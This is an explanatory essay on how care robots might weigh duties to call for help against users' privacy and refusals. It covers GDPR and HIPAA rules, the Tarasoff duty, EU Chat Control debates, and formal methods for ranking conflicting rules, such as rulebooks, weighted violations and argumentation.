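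In *The additive fallacy*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (1988) argued against giving each factor a score and adding up the scores. As Townsend and colleagues explain, Kagan thought that a factor's contribution often depends on which other factors are present.

Suppose a robot gives 3 points to calling an ambulance because a user is on the floor, and subtracts 5 because she says no when asked. The total is −2, so it does not call. Now suppose she misheard the question and thought the robot was offering her tea. Her "no" should then count for nothing, leaving a total of 3. To get this result by adding, the designers would have to award 5 points whenever a user mishears a question. But then a user sitting comfortably who misheard an offer of tea would also score 5, and the robot would call an ambulance. Mishearing removes the refusal as a reason not to call without itself being a reason to call,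 so it is an undercutting defeater in Pollock's sense.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples in which it is not, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, argues that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features. A designer can often make addition work by describing the features more fully, for example by scoring "an informed refusal" instead of "a refusal". But someone then has to decide which facts belong together, and that decision requires most of the moral judgement.

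Townsend and colleagues also suggest that stakeholders could make these judgements more fairly by using an idea from John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles without knowing what position they would occupy in society. In experiments that Townsend and colleagues cite, people who chose this way were more likely to favour whoever would be worst off. A stakeholder who might turn out to be the neighbour has a strong reason to want the robot to call for help in the fire. In the case of the fall, the same stakeholder might turn out to be a clear-headed woman who wants to be left alone or a confused one who needs help, and so has reason to want a robot that tries to tell the two apart.

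### Why comfort usually yields first

Most people would accept a loud siren to escape a fire, even if they would object to a camera in the bathroom. The noise stops when the alarm does, but a disclosure can last much longer, because nobody can make a relative forget what they have learned or be sure that a video has no copies. Privacy also limits other people's power over a person. Relatives who learn about every fall may start pressing that person to move into a care home.

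Comfort should not yield when discomfort becomes harmful. The people Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed worried about startling frail residents, and residents asked that the robot signal before overtaking them in a corridor. A sudden siren could cause the kind of fall the robot is there to detect. Severe distress can matter more than privacy, as in the dressing robot's curtain rule.

Comfort also should not yield when disturbing someone would achieve nothing. After the woman's fall, a siren would frighten her without bringing help any sooner than a quiet call would. In the fire, a siren may wake the neighbours, so the noise is worthwhile.

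Repeated false alarms are another exception. Each may be only a small annoyance, but together they may lead a user to switch the robot off and lose its protection altogether.

### What older people and carers say they want

Xi and Oehlberg (2026), in *Rules for Robots*, studied what privacy rules older people would give a robot. Their six participants, two couples and two individuals aged 71 to 82 in Calgary, had not used a social robot before. Each took part in five sessions at home. The paper draws on the last two, in which participants filled in a worksheet about the robot's rules and wrote stories about privacy going wrong.

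All six participants said they wanted "total", "full" or "complete" control over the rules. Several also wanted the robot to reveal nothing by default, though not in every situation. One participant, Don, would not mind the robot calling somebody if he was on the floor after a heart attack, but he considered news about his medication a different matter.

A strict privacy default can fail in an emergency. In a story by a participant called Karen, a woman collapses at home, and her robot's privacy rule prevents it from telling emergency responders about her medicines. She changes the rule after she returns from hospital. Xi and Oehlberg suggest that robots should start with a strict default and that users should add permissions over time. This is reasonable for everyday gossip, but the woman in Karen's story discovers the missing permission only when she needs it. It would be safer to ask users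 about emergencies when they set up the robot.

If they lost the ability to make decisions, Karen, Bill and a man who chose the name Historic wanted the robot controlled by someone to whom they had already given legal authority, such as power of attorney. Historic also wanted a second person to witness important changes. This is a sensible precaution. Xi and Oehlberg cite an estimate that as many as 10% of older Canadians experience abuse, and the abuser may well be the person in charge. Another participant, John, described a robot that embarrasses its owner by revealing the owner's memory loss to a friend. Declining health can be a reason for stricter privacy as well as for more alarms.

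Zhong and Schmiedel's study covered a wider range of people. It included five residents of a Swiss nursing home, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks. The researchers also held two focus groups and showed residents a real robot in one of them.

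Caregivers and therapists wanted the robot to tell them when a resident refused therapy. The caregivers were also reluctant to let some residents walk back to their rooms alone. One said that some residents cannot assess the danger, and that safety then comes first. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot try to persuade the resident, accept their decision and then notify staff. This works fairly well in a nursing home, where staff are already responsible for the residents. It does not work for the woman in her kitchen, because she has refused to let the system notify anybody.

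The same paper describes research by Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who ranked autonomy above safety, privacy and other values for robots in older people's homes, and then held focus groups with older people and carers. The groups supported this ranking except where safety was at risk, which is when an alarm matters. In the dispute over bathroom cameras, medical staff were concerned about dignity and wanted the filming to stop when the older person asked, while caregivers thought they needed to watch to do their job.

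These findings can settle some questions that only the people affected can answer, such as whether residents consider a knock enough before the robot enters, or whether the user would prefer a call to her daughter or to a stranger. When only the user is at risk, her informed preference should usually decide what the robot does. Interviews can also reveal exceptions that designers have missed, as Karen's story did.

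These studies are much weaker evidence about real emergencies. Xi and Oehlberg's participants considered themselves healthy, and the researchers judged that none had a cognitive impairment. Zhong and Schmiedel asked about walking to therapy. People may want something quite different in a real emergency from what they want when they imagine one. Counting how often participants mention a value can also mislead. Participants in the nursing home mentioned autonomy less often than safety, but Zhong and Schmiedel think this may be because autonomy came up mainly when residents refused therapy, whereas safety was relevant to every task.

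Even perfect evidence about preferences would not show what the robot ought to do. Townsend and colleagues say their method describes what people choose, not whether they choose rightly. The woman's wish for silence does not give her the right to decide how much smoke her neighbours have to breathe. If nine out of ten users would want a call after a fall, that is a good reason to make calling the default, but it does not entitle the robot to ignore the tenth user when she says no.

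## What does the law say about privacy in an emergency?

In an emergency, legislators and courts usually permit someone who holds private information to share it, and only rarely require them to. R2 requires the robot to call after a smoke alarm, but the robot's designers created that duty, so they need the law only to permit the call. Without that permission, R2 would make the robot do something its operator is not legally allowed to do.

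### When a life is at risk

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in the UK in an amended form, requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, including sharing it. Article 6(1)(d) provides one for emergencies, when an organisation needs to use a person's data to protect the "vital interests" of that person or anyone else. Recital 46, an explanatory note in the regulation, describes these as interests essential for life. *Vital interests*, published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concludes that the ground generally covers only matters of life and death.

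A fire in an occupied home meets that standard, so R2's call is normally lawful. The robot may give the fire service the address and say that somebody is inside. The woman in the kitchen might, however, have refused any call. Article 6(1)(d) does not mention refusal, but Thomas Helbing's *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, concludes that the ground is usually unavailable when a person who can decide for themselves refuses.

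The operator has a better argument if the smoke also threatens her neighbours, because their lives count too. Recital 46 reserves this argument for cases where no other ground clearly applies, so the ICO suggests considering "legitimate interests", a ground that requires the operator to weigh the neighbours' safety against the woman's rights. The call should pass that test easily, because several lives are at stake and it would disclose little more than an address.

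R3 is harder to justify on the vital interests ground because many falls do not endanger anyone's life, such as when a user slips and complains of a sore wrist. But a user who does not respond may be in mortal danger. In the ICO's example, an employee falls unconscious after a severe allergic reaction, and the employer may call an ambulance and tell the crew about the employee's health.

The UK recently added a legal ground for using personal data called "recognised legitimate interest". Mondaq's *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest* explains that an organisation using it does not have to weigh its interests against those of the person concerned. One of its conditions covers emergencies, but that condition will rarely apply to a care robot. ICO's *Emergencies condition* limits it to events that threaten serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national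 security, such as pandemics and extreme weather. A customer falling seriously ill or a fire at a company's warehouse does not qualify, so a single fall or kitchen fire would probably not qualify either.

Another condition, for safeguarding, fits some of ALMI's users better. According to the ICO's *Safeguarding condition*, it applies when an organisation reasonably suspects that an adult needs care and support, is at risk of harm, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. A diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment would not establish all three. Even when the condition applies, an organisation must also satisfy a stricter rule to share health information.

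### Health data and refusal

That rule is Article 9 of the GDPR, which forbids the use of health data, with ten exceptions. Recital 35 defines health data to include any information about a person's physical state, whatever its source. The message "she has fallen and may have broken her hip" is therefore health data, while "there is smoke at this address" is not.

The exceptions work like "unless" clauses with no response of their own, since they lift the ban without requiring anyone to share anything. The emergency exception, Article 9(2)(c), again covers the vital interests of the person or of someone else. But *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* limits it to cases where the person the data describe is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". The ICO therefore concludes that an organisation cannot rely on vital interests to share health data if a person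 who is able to consent refuses.

Here is how this compares with R3 and its repaired version, R3', when the robot's call would reveal the fall.

| State of the person on the floor | Does the GDPR permit the call? | R3 | R3' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Yes, with explicit consent | Requires it | Requires it |
| Understands the risk and refuses | Not on the vital interests ground | Forbids it for 4 minutes | Forbids it for 1 minute |
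| Unconscious | Yes, if their life may be at risk | Forbids it for 4 minutes | Requires it |
| Too confused to decide | Yes, if their life may be at risk | Forbids it for 4 minutes | Forbids it for 1 minute |

R3's treatment of silence is only partly correct in law. Under Recital 32, silence does not count as consent, so the robot cannot treat an unconscious user as having agreed. But besides the exception for consent, the law also has an emergency exception for people who cannot give it. R3 has a condition for consent but none for incapacity. The userResponsive measure in R3' supplies part of that missing condition.

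The time limits do not match the law, because a refusal does not expire under the GDPR after four minutes or after one. If the robot waits for R3's ban to end and then reports the woman's hip against her wishes, it obeys R3, but its operator may have broken Article 9. Shortening the ban to one minute makes this more likely. The operator needs a new fact before the call, such as the woman changing her mind or losing consciousness, so the robot should check on her again first.

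Someone also has to decide whether she can consent, and asking "Are you okay?" tests almost none of the abilities that the law considers. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision does not prove that they can't. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it or communicate a choice.

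Other exceptions may apply even when she refuses. Article 9(2)(h) permits the use of health data to provide health or social care, if that use is based on law or a contract with a health professional and the people handling the data have a duty of secrecy. A nursing home may therefore be able to tell its own nurses about a fall, even though a company that sells robots to the public could not tell a neighbour.

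Article 9 also affects what the robot may say in a fire. The emergency exception applies only if the woman is unable to consent, even when her neighbours' lives are in danger, so the operator cannot use it to disclose her injury while she is able to refuse. The robot can still report the fire, and it can probably add that one person is in the kitchen, which tells firefighters where to look without describing her health. If they need to know that she cannot walk, the operator should find another exception or obtain her explicit consent when it sets up the robot. But she may withdraw that consent later, and a refusal from the kitchen floor could well count as withdrawing it.

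### How much the robot may disclose

A legal ground for making a call does not allow the robot to share all the data it holds. Under Recital 39 of the GDPR, organisations should use personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve their purpose by other means, and should limit the data to what that purpose requires. The second requirement is called data minimisation, and eCall's short message is an example.

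For R2, the necessary information is the address, the signs of fire and the number of people inside. The user's medical history and a recording of the past hour are not necessary. For R3, the robot should first ask the user what is wrong, because the answer may show that nobody needs to come. The ICO states that the vital interests ground does not apply if an organisation could reasonably protect the person in a less intrusive way. If the user is unconscious, there may be no less intrusive way.

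These limits should not make an operator hesitate in a real emergency. ICO's *Data sharing in an urgent situation or in an emergency* advises organisations to share what is necessary and proportionate, and warns that withholding data can do more harm than sharing it. It also advises them to plan in advance what they may need to share and, if they cannot record their reasons at the time, to do so afterwards. But this advice does not create a duty to call, and Article 9 still protects a capable person who refuses.

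The emergency ground also does not justify watching someone all day in case an emergency occurs. Helbing describes it as a provision for acute individual cases, not for permanent or routine processing. An operator whose robot films continuously to detect falls therefore needs one legal ground for the filming and may need another for the call for help.

### American health privacy law

In the United States, the main federal privacy rule for health information comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It contains several permissions that matter in an emergency:

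- A health provider may share information with another provider for treatment, without the patient's consent.
- It may share information to prevent or reduce a serious and imminent threat to anyone's health or safety, if it believes in good faith that this is necessary and the recipient is reasonably able to help.
- It may tell relatives or friends involved in a patient's care what they need to know. If the patient is present and able to decide, they must have the chance to object. If the patient is incapacitated, the provider uses its professional judgement about their best interests.

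A refusal therefore has different effects under HIPAA and the GDPR. If a hospital covered by HIPAA ran the care robot, the woman could generally stop it from telling her daughter about the fall, but her objection alone would not make telling paramedics unlawful. Under the GDPR, the operator would need an exception other than vital interests to tell either her daughter or the paramedics. In either case, she could still refuse treatment when the paramedics arrived.

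All three provisions permit disclosure but do not require it. HIPAA itself requires disclosure only to patients who ask for their own records and to the federal health department for enforcement. A provider that kept silent about a fall would not break HIPAA, though it might breach a contract or a professional duty of care.

"Good faith" and "professional judgement" also require a person who can believe and judge. If the robot calls without consulting anybody, its operator has to exercise that judgement in advance by deciding which signs of danger justify a call. Many home robots fall outside the rule because HIPAA covers only health insurers, most health providers, certain data-processing bodies and companies that handle health information for them. A company that sells a robot directly to a family is usually none of these.

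### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The best-known duty to act on private information comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Two months later Poddar killed her, and her parents sued.

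The court held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This also applies if the therapist should have determined it by professional standards. Depending on the case, the therapist might warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. People often call this a duty to warn, as the court did in its 1974 decision, but in 1976 the court replaced that with a broader duty to protect.

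Later courts and legislators limited the duty. In *Bellah v. Greenspan* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not told a patient's parents that she might kill herself. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the state's Supreme Court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, because there was no identifiable victim. A 1985 California statute restricted therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable person. Other states differ. In 1999, the Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt a duty to warn because Texas law allowed but did not require therapists to report such threats to the police or medical staff.

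*Tarasoff* and *Bellah* distinguish danger to others from danger to oneself, much as Mill's harm principle does. On that distinction, the danger to the neighbours could support a duty to call about the fire, but the woman's broken hip could not support a duty to call. This is only an analogy, because the California duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, which a company that sells robots does not have with its customers.

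The 1985 statute also removed an incentive to watch patients more closely. Therapists have much more reason to look for signs of danger in everyone they treat if they are liable for dangers they should have noticed than if they are liable only for threats communicated to them. A duty on robot operators would raise the same question of how much watching the law encourages, and a robot can watch for far longer than a therapist can.

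### Who is responsible when a machine calls

A robot has no legal duties. The GDPR binds the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, and any processor that handles data for the controller. If a care provider chooses the robot's rules and receives its alerts, the provider is a controller. The robot's maker may also be one if the company stores recordings for its own purposes.

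Relatives who set up a robot at home are often exempt from the GDPR, which does not cover purely personal or household activities. It does apply to controllers and processors that provide the means for those activities (Recital 18). A daughter may therefore be free to receive alerts about her mother, while the company whose servers deliver them has to comply. People can claim compensation for unlawful processing unless the controller proves that it was not in any way responsible (Recital 146). An operator that chose the rule that triggered a call would struggle to prove that.

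People who receive an alert can have a legal duty to act on it. German criminal law, for example, punishes a person who fails to give necessary help in an accident when they could reasonably be expected to give it. An operator in an alarm centre who ignored a robot's message might commit that offence. English law imposes no such general duty on strangers, though a care provider owes its clients a duty of care.

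The EU's AI Act creates no general duty for an AI system to call for help and no new permission to share personal data, and it leaves the GDPR in force. It does affect how companies build and run some of these robots. For example, inferring a user's distress from their face and voice would probably count as emotion recognition, which the Act bans in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes as high-risk elsewhere. Companies must manage the risks of a high-risk system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also report serious incidents, such as a death the system caused, but these reports go to a regulator after the event.

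Under the Act's original timetable, most of these high-risk duties applied from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. On either timetable, R2 is still a duty the robot's designers chose to create.

### Chat Control and the fear of robot informants

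Some critics worry that legislators will go further and require machines to look for wrongdoing. In *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, Akalin and Giaretta (2026) examine an EU proposal against child sexual abuse that opponents call "Chat Control". The Commission's May 2022 version would have let authorities order communication services to scan users' messages for abuse material and attempts to groom children.

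Akalin and Giaretta argue that such a law could apply to robots. The proposal covers publicly available services that let people exchange information directly, unless communication is only a minor feature. A care robot that carries video calls between a patient and relatives could qualify. So could AV1, a small robot that sits in a classroom on behalf of an absent child. More than 1,600 AV1 robots were active in Europe in 2021. The proposal also covers companies that store information at a user's request, which might include a video message that a patient records for a carer. ALMI would be less likely to qualify if its only outside communication were an emergency call.

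Scanning would differ from R2 because a service looking for abuse in conversations must examine innocent ones too, whereas a smoke detector can trigger a call without recording anything anyone says. Akalin and Giaretta add that the scanning system would give attackers another way in. They cite researchers who found that the robot maker Unitree had shipped humanoid and four-legged robots with fixed access keys built in.

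In late 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning from its version. Akalin and Giaretta doubt that this removes the pressure to scan, because companies would still have to assess and reduce the risk of abuse on their services. No company can eliminate that risk, so a regulator could always ask for more, and scanning would be an obvious way to show compliance.

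This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but Akalin and Giaretta's main example goes well beyond the proposal. They imagine an old man called Frank, whose robot tells his health provider when he jokes about skipping his pills and later refuses to open the door. The proposal doesn't cover medicines or doors. They present the story as a warning rather than a prediction, and it depends on their assumption that detection systems tend to spread beyond their original purpose.

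Voluntary scanning is already lawful. A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules lapsed on 3 April 2026, and the Council reinstated it in July, to last until April 2028. Mondaq's *Chat Control* says the Council did this without the European Parliament's consent, but CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the new rules include amendments Parliament adopted on 9 July, which exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* explains that the exemption permits companies to scan but does not require it. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan.

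The permanent law was still under negotiation in early December 2026. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org, says that talks were due to end on 8 December and no agreement was in sight. The Council and the Commission wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent, and a leaked Irish proposal would have removed the explicit protection for encrypted messages. More than 600 scientists from 34 countries objected, partly because the detection software makes too many mistakes. In *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, O’Keeffe (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns against child abuse material, warned that children's safety online was at risk without a prompt agreement.

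Parliament wanted compulsory scanning, but only of suspects and, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, only with a judge's approval. That duty would intrude on fewer people than a permission to scan. If the law came to cover care robots, a company with permission could scan every family's unencrypted video calls, but under Parliament's duty it would have to scan only the calls of people a judge had named.

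## How can a system work out which rule ranks higher?

The law usually allows a care robot's operator to report a fire despite the user's refusal, but the designers still have to make the robot rank R2 above R3. They can fix the order of the rules, assign a penalty to each breach, have the robot compare arguments, or ask people to settle each foreseeable conflict in advance. These methods give the same result in easy cases but can give different results when the robot must choose between one breach of an important rule and many breaches of a lesser one.

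An invented case shows the difference. A block of sheltered flats has one care system, with a camera in every flat. An alarm rule requires the system to report any fire, and a privacy rule forbids it to switch on the camera in a flat whose resident has refused filming. One evening a smoke alarm goes off in the corridor. The smoke could be coming from any flat, all the residents have refused filming, and the alarm centre sends a crew only after the system has confirmed a fire on camera. The system can switch on every camera, or leave them off and miss the alarm. For the methods that need numbers, the invented penalties are 100 for a missed alarm and 5 for each intrusion.

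### A fixed order of rules

The simplest method needs only a list of rules from most to least important. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, describe how programs that reason about law use such a list. When two conflicting rules both apply, the higher-ranked one prevails, as in Horty's theory of defaults. Ranking R2 above R3 is therefore enough to make the robot call after a smoke alarm.

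Often the system has to choose between plans that break rules to different degrees. Lexicographic ordering extends the fixed list to such choices. It works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same:

1. List the possible plans and measure how badly each one breaks each rule.
2. Keep only the plans that break the top rule least.
3. Among those, keep the plans that break the second rule least, and continue down the list.
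4. Carry out any plan that remains.

In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues used this idea in "rulebooks" for self-driving cars. Each rule gives a possible drive a score, which is zero for full compliance and rises as the breach gets worse. The designers may leave some rules unranked relative to each other. If one drive does better on one of two such rules and another drive does better on the other, neither drive ranks above the other.

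In the block of flats, the alarm rule ranks above the privacy rule. The system can follow the alarm rule only by switching on the cameras, so it does, however many flats the block has. The privacy rule would affect the choice only if two plans served the alarm rule equally well, for instance if heat sensors could confirm the fire as quickly as the cameras.

This spares the designers from having to say how many intrusions a fire is worth, but exact ties are rare once the system measures breaches of the top rule finely. Suppose the block has 21 flats. Using all the cameras would confirm the fire in 10 seconds, while checking only the three flats nearest the smoke detector would take 15. If the system measures a breach of the alarm rule by the delay, it will film 18 more homes to save five seconds.

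Designers can allow some tolerance, for example by considering every plan within five seconds of the fastest and choosing the least intrusive. They should always measure from the fastest plan. If the system instead compared plans in pairs and treated any gap of up to five seconds as a tie, its preferences could form a loop. It might prefer a 15-second plan to a 10-second one because the slower plan films fewer people, and a 20-second plan to the 15-second one for the same reason, but then prefer the 10-second plan to the 20-second one because the gap is more than five seconds.

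A fixed order also fails if the designers forget to rank two rules that conflict. Governatori and Mullins consider what a legal reasoner should conclude when one rule requires an action, another forbids it and nothing determines which rule prevails. They reject the conclusion that the person may neither act nor refrain. They also reject the conclusion that the law has no answer, since a judge has to decide the case. They conclude that both options are permitted. That may work for a court, but it would leave a robot without guidance on whether to call.

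The ranking applies only to conflicts that the program recognises. In one of Governatori and Mullins's examples, one rule forbids any fire in a forest and another tells park rangers to light their fires with a gas burner. The two conflict because using the burner means lighting a fire. Governatori and Mullins suggest adding a rule that a ban on something normally extends to anything that involves it. The program can then use the ranking to resolve the conflict. A similar rule would let the program recognise the conflict between a duty to call for help and a ban on sharing the user's location.

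Designers can also attach a follow-up duty to the lower-ranked rule. Governatori and Mullins describe a company that planned to use two ships for two contracts. One ship sank, so the company could not carry out both contracts, but the court still ordered it to pay damages for the one it dropped. In their notation, a rule can have a main duty and a second duty that applies if someone breaks the first. Designers could use this to give R3 a second duty to provide the explanation owed to an overridden user.

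### Adding up the costs

With weighted violations, each rule has a penalty for breaking it, and the system picks the plan with the lowest total penalty. In the block of flats, the result depends on how many residents have refused.

| Flats to film | Cost of filming | Cost of missing the alarm | Choice with weights | Choice with the alarm rule ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | Film | Film |
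| 19 | 95 | 100 | Film | Film |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | Either | Film |
| 21 | 105 | 100 | Miss the alarm | Film |
| 40 | 200 | 100 | Miss the alarm | Film |

Few people would leave a fire unreported to spare 21 residents a few seconds on camera, which suggests the weight for a missed alarm is too low. Raising it to 1,000 would move the threshold from 21 flats to 201. In a block of 40 flats, the weights for intrusions add up to at most 200, so any weight above 200 for a missed alarm gives the same choice as the fixed order. Weights can therefore give the same results as a fixed order if designers know the largest number of lesser breaches that could occur.

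Weights also handle the five-second problem better. If each second of delay carries a penalty of 1, filming all 21 flats has a penalty of 10 for the delay and 105 for the intrusions, or 115 in total. Filming the nearest three has a penalty of 15 for the delay and 15 for the intrusions, or 30 in total, so the system accepts the extra five seconds.

Real robots rarely know exactly what their actions will lead to. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) developed a version of the method that accounts for chance and tested it on a simulated vacuum cleaning robot. The robot had four rules with different weights: keep the rooms clean (1), do not talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and do not let people get injured (40,000).

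The method works as follows:

1. The designers give the robot a model of its surroundings, with its possible actions and the probability of each result.
2. At every step, the robot may keep or suspend each rule. Suspending a rule costs its weight.
3. Later costs count for less, with each step counting 1% less than the one before.
4. The program finds the way of acting with the lowest expected total cost.

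In one scenario, broken glass is on the floor of one room and a person is in the next. The robot cannot warn the person, who has a one in eight chance of walking in at each time step. Ignoring the glass for one step would carry a penalty of at least 5,001, with 5,000 for the risk of injury and 1 for the dirty floor. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, but the penalty for that is only 200, so the robot vacuums.

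In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. Reaching them takes one step, and there is an 80% chance they will still be talking. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 3.96. After the warning, the robot leaves the glass where it is, which permanently breaks the cleaning rule and adds a penalty of 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call.

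Almost all of that total comes from the dirty floor. If the cleaning rule had a weight of 2 instead of 1, the total for warning the person and leaving the glass would be 203.96, and the robot would vacuum instead, damaging itself. Reducing the discount from 1% to 0.5% a step would have the same effect, because a permanent breach would then count for 200 instead of 100. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that discounting future wrongs at all is debatable. A designer who adjusted the discount for technical reasons could change the robot's moral choices without noticing.

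The robot behaved sensibly in all four scenarios that Kasenberg and Scheutz tested. But they chose the weights themselves, so the tests show that the robot follows its weights but not whether other people would choose the same ones. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of rules. Four rules give 16 combinations of kept and suspended rules at each step, while the 39 rules written for ALMI would give about 550 billion.

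Kasenberg and Scheutz also describe a compromise in which the system ranks the rules first and uses weights only among rules of equal rank. The block's designers could put the alarm rule and a rule on other threats to life in the top rank, and use weights to choose between filming people, waking them and disturbing their visitors.

### Forbidding an action or pricing it

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested a strict ban and a penalty for breaking the rule on the same task. A simulated robot arm had to push a cube to the opposite side of a three-by-three grid without entering the centre square. It could enter that square if it first took the cube to a check-in square, and this exception ranked above the ban.

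One version of the robot ignored the rules. Another discarded any action that it predicted would be illegal. A third gave each illegal action a penalty equal to that for ending up half a square further from the goal. Each version made 400 attempts.

| Treatment of the ban | Reached the goal | Obeyed the ban on the centre square |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Priced each violation | 95.8% | 44.8% |
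| Discarded illegal actions | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The strict version obeyed its rules far more often but failed a third of its tasks, partly because a violation could make it freeze. One rule stopped the arm whenever the other rules permitted both entering the centre and staying out. Stopping is a reasonable default for an arm pushing a cube, but a care robot that stopped when a smoke alarm went off would fail to call for help, so its designers would need a different default.

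The strict version still broke the ban in about a third of its attempts because it often mispredicted where the cube would end up. When Waldner and colleagues gave it the cube's true position, it obeyed 93% of the time. Keeping a wider margin around the centre square also raised obedience, from about 65% to 88.7%, and the robot reached its goal more often. Position errors also triggered a rule requiring the robot to leave the centre if it was already there. This rule was triggered 129 times in the strict version, and the cube was somewhere else in 68 of those cases. A correct ranking does not help much if the robot applies it to the wrong facts, so designers also have to decide how certain the robot must be before it acts.

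The results also depend on what counts as a breach. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same attempts, counting a breach only when the cube's centre, rather than any part of it, entered the square. The strict version's obedience rose from 65.5% to 94.8%. A care robot's designers would have to make similar decisions, such as whether a call that the robot cancels after one ring breaks R3.

### Arguments that attack each other

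Fixed orders and weights both rely on designers to list the relevant rules in advance. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, object that some emergencies will not fit the list. For example, bollards that keep vehicles out of a park protect the people in it, but they also block the ambulance when someone there has a heart attack. Bench-Capon and Modgil want systems to reason about the values behind a rule and so recognize when obeying it would defeat its purpose.

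One proposed method is formal argumentation. An argument consists of a conclusion and the reasons for it. It can attack another argument by rebutting or undercutting it, as Pollock's defeaters do, or by showing that one of its assumptions is false. The system accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else defeats either, the system can justify accepting either one and needs another way to choose.

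Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, apply this to a smart home whose sensors detect a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The arguments come from several sources:

- The parents want to hear about bad behaviour, and do not want the police involved once they know.
- The law treats the smoking as illegal and requires a report to the police.
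- The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.
- The teenager replies that smoking for medical reasons should not count as illegal.
- The house's own observations indicate that the smoking is recreational.

The last argument defeats the teenager's. This leaves the legal argument for calling the police and the parents' and manufacturer's arguments against it. To choose between them, the 2019 version ranks the values behind the arguments, with legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, serving customers and health. One method picks the side with the highest-ranked value, so the house calls the police. Another compares each side's lowest-ranked value, which is health for both, so the result is a tie. If privacy ranked first, the first method would have the house tell only the parents. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given,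 so the argumentation explains the decision but does not justify the ranking.

### Jiminy's three stages

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, developed a later version that delays ranking for as long as possible. Their program, Jiminy, gives moral advice to another system. It starts by checking whether any stakeholder has a rule about the situation. If a hospital's smart system detects smoke and everyone's rules favour sounding the fire alarm, Jiminy recommends the alarm and no further reasoning is necessary. Otherwise it goes through up to three stages:

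1. It compares the arguments that each stakeholder can make from their own rules, because some of these may defeat others.
2. It combines everyone's rules, which can produce arguments that no stakeholder could make alone.
3. If the conflict remains, it uses rules about the context to decide whose arguments take priority.

The 2023 paper's example of a smart speaker that overhears a possible threat shows the second stage most clearly. One rule, from the manufacturer, is that a company registered in Norway is doing business there. Another, from the law, is that companies doing business there must comply with the GDPR. The system needs both rules to conclude that this manufacturer must comply.

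The marijuana example can go through the same stages. In the first, the house's observations defeat the teenager's argument. In the second, the manufacturer no longer objects, because it makes an exception for legally required reports and the law requires this one. The parents' position still conflicts with the law. Liao and colleagues suggest that the law could override other stakeholders when a life is in danger, but the teenager's smoking is unlikely to meet that condition, so the house would need some other rule for the third stage.

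In the block of flats, the residents' refusals support leaving the cameras off, and the danger to life supports switching them on. Neither argument defeats the other. If the care company points out that its consent form covered only filming during daily care, the refusals no longer apply to the fire, so the argument for filming succeeds without any ranking. But if one resident had written "not even in an emergency" on the form, the conflict would return for that flat. Jiminy would then need its third stage, where a rule that the law prevails when lives are at risk could lead it to switch the camera on, provided the law supported filming.

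The number of flats doesn't matter here unless someone makes an argument about it. Twenty-one refusals for the same reason count no more than one, but with weights, the twenty-first refusal would change the result.

Jiminy also allows a permission to defeat a duty, but not the reverse. This suits legal exceptions that permit, but do not require, an operator to share information in an emergency.

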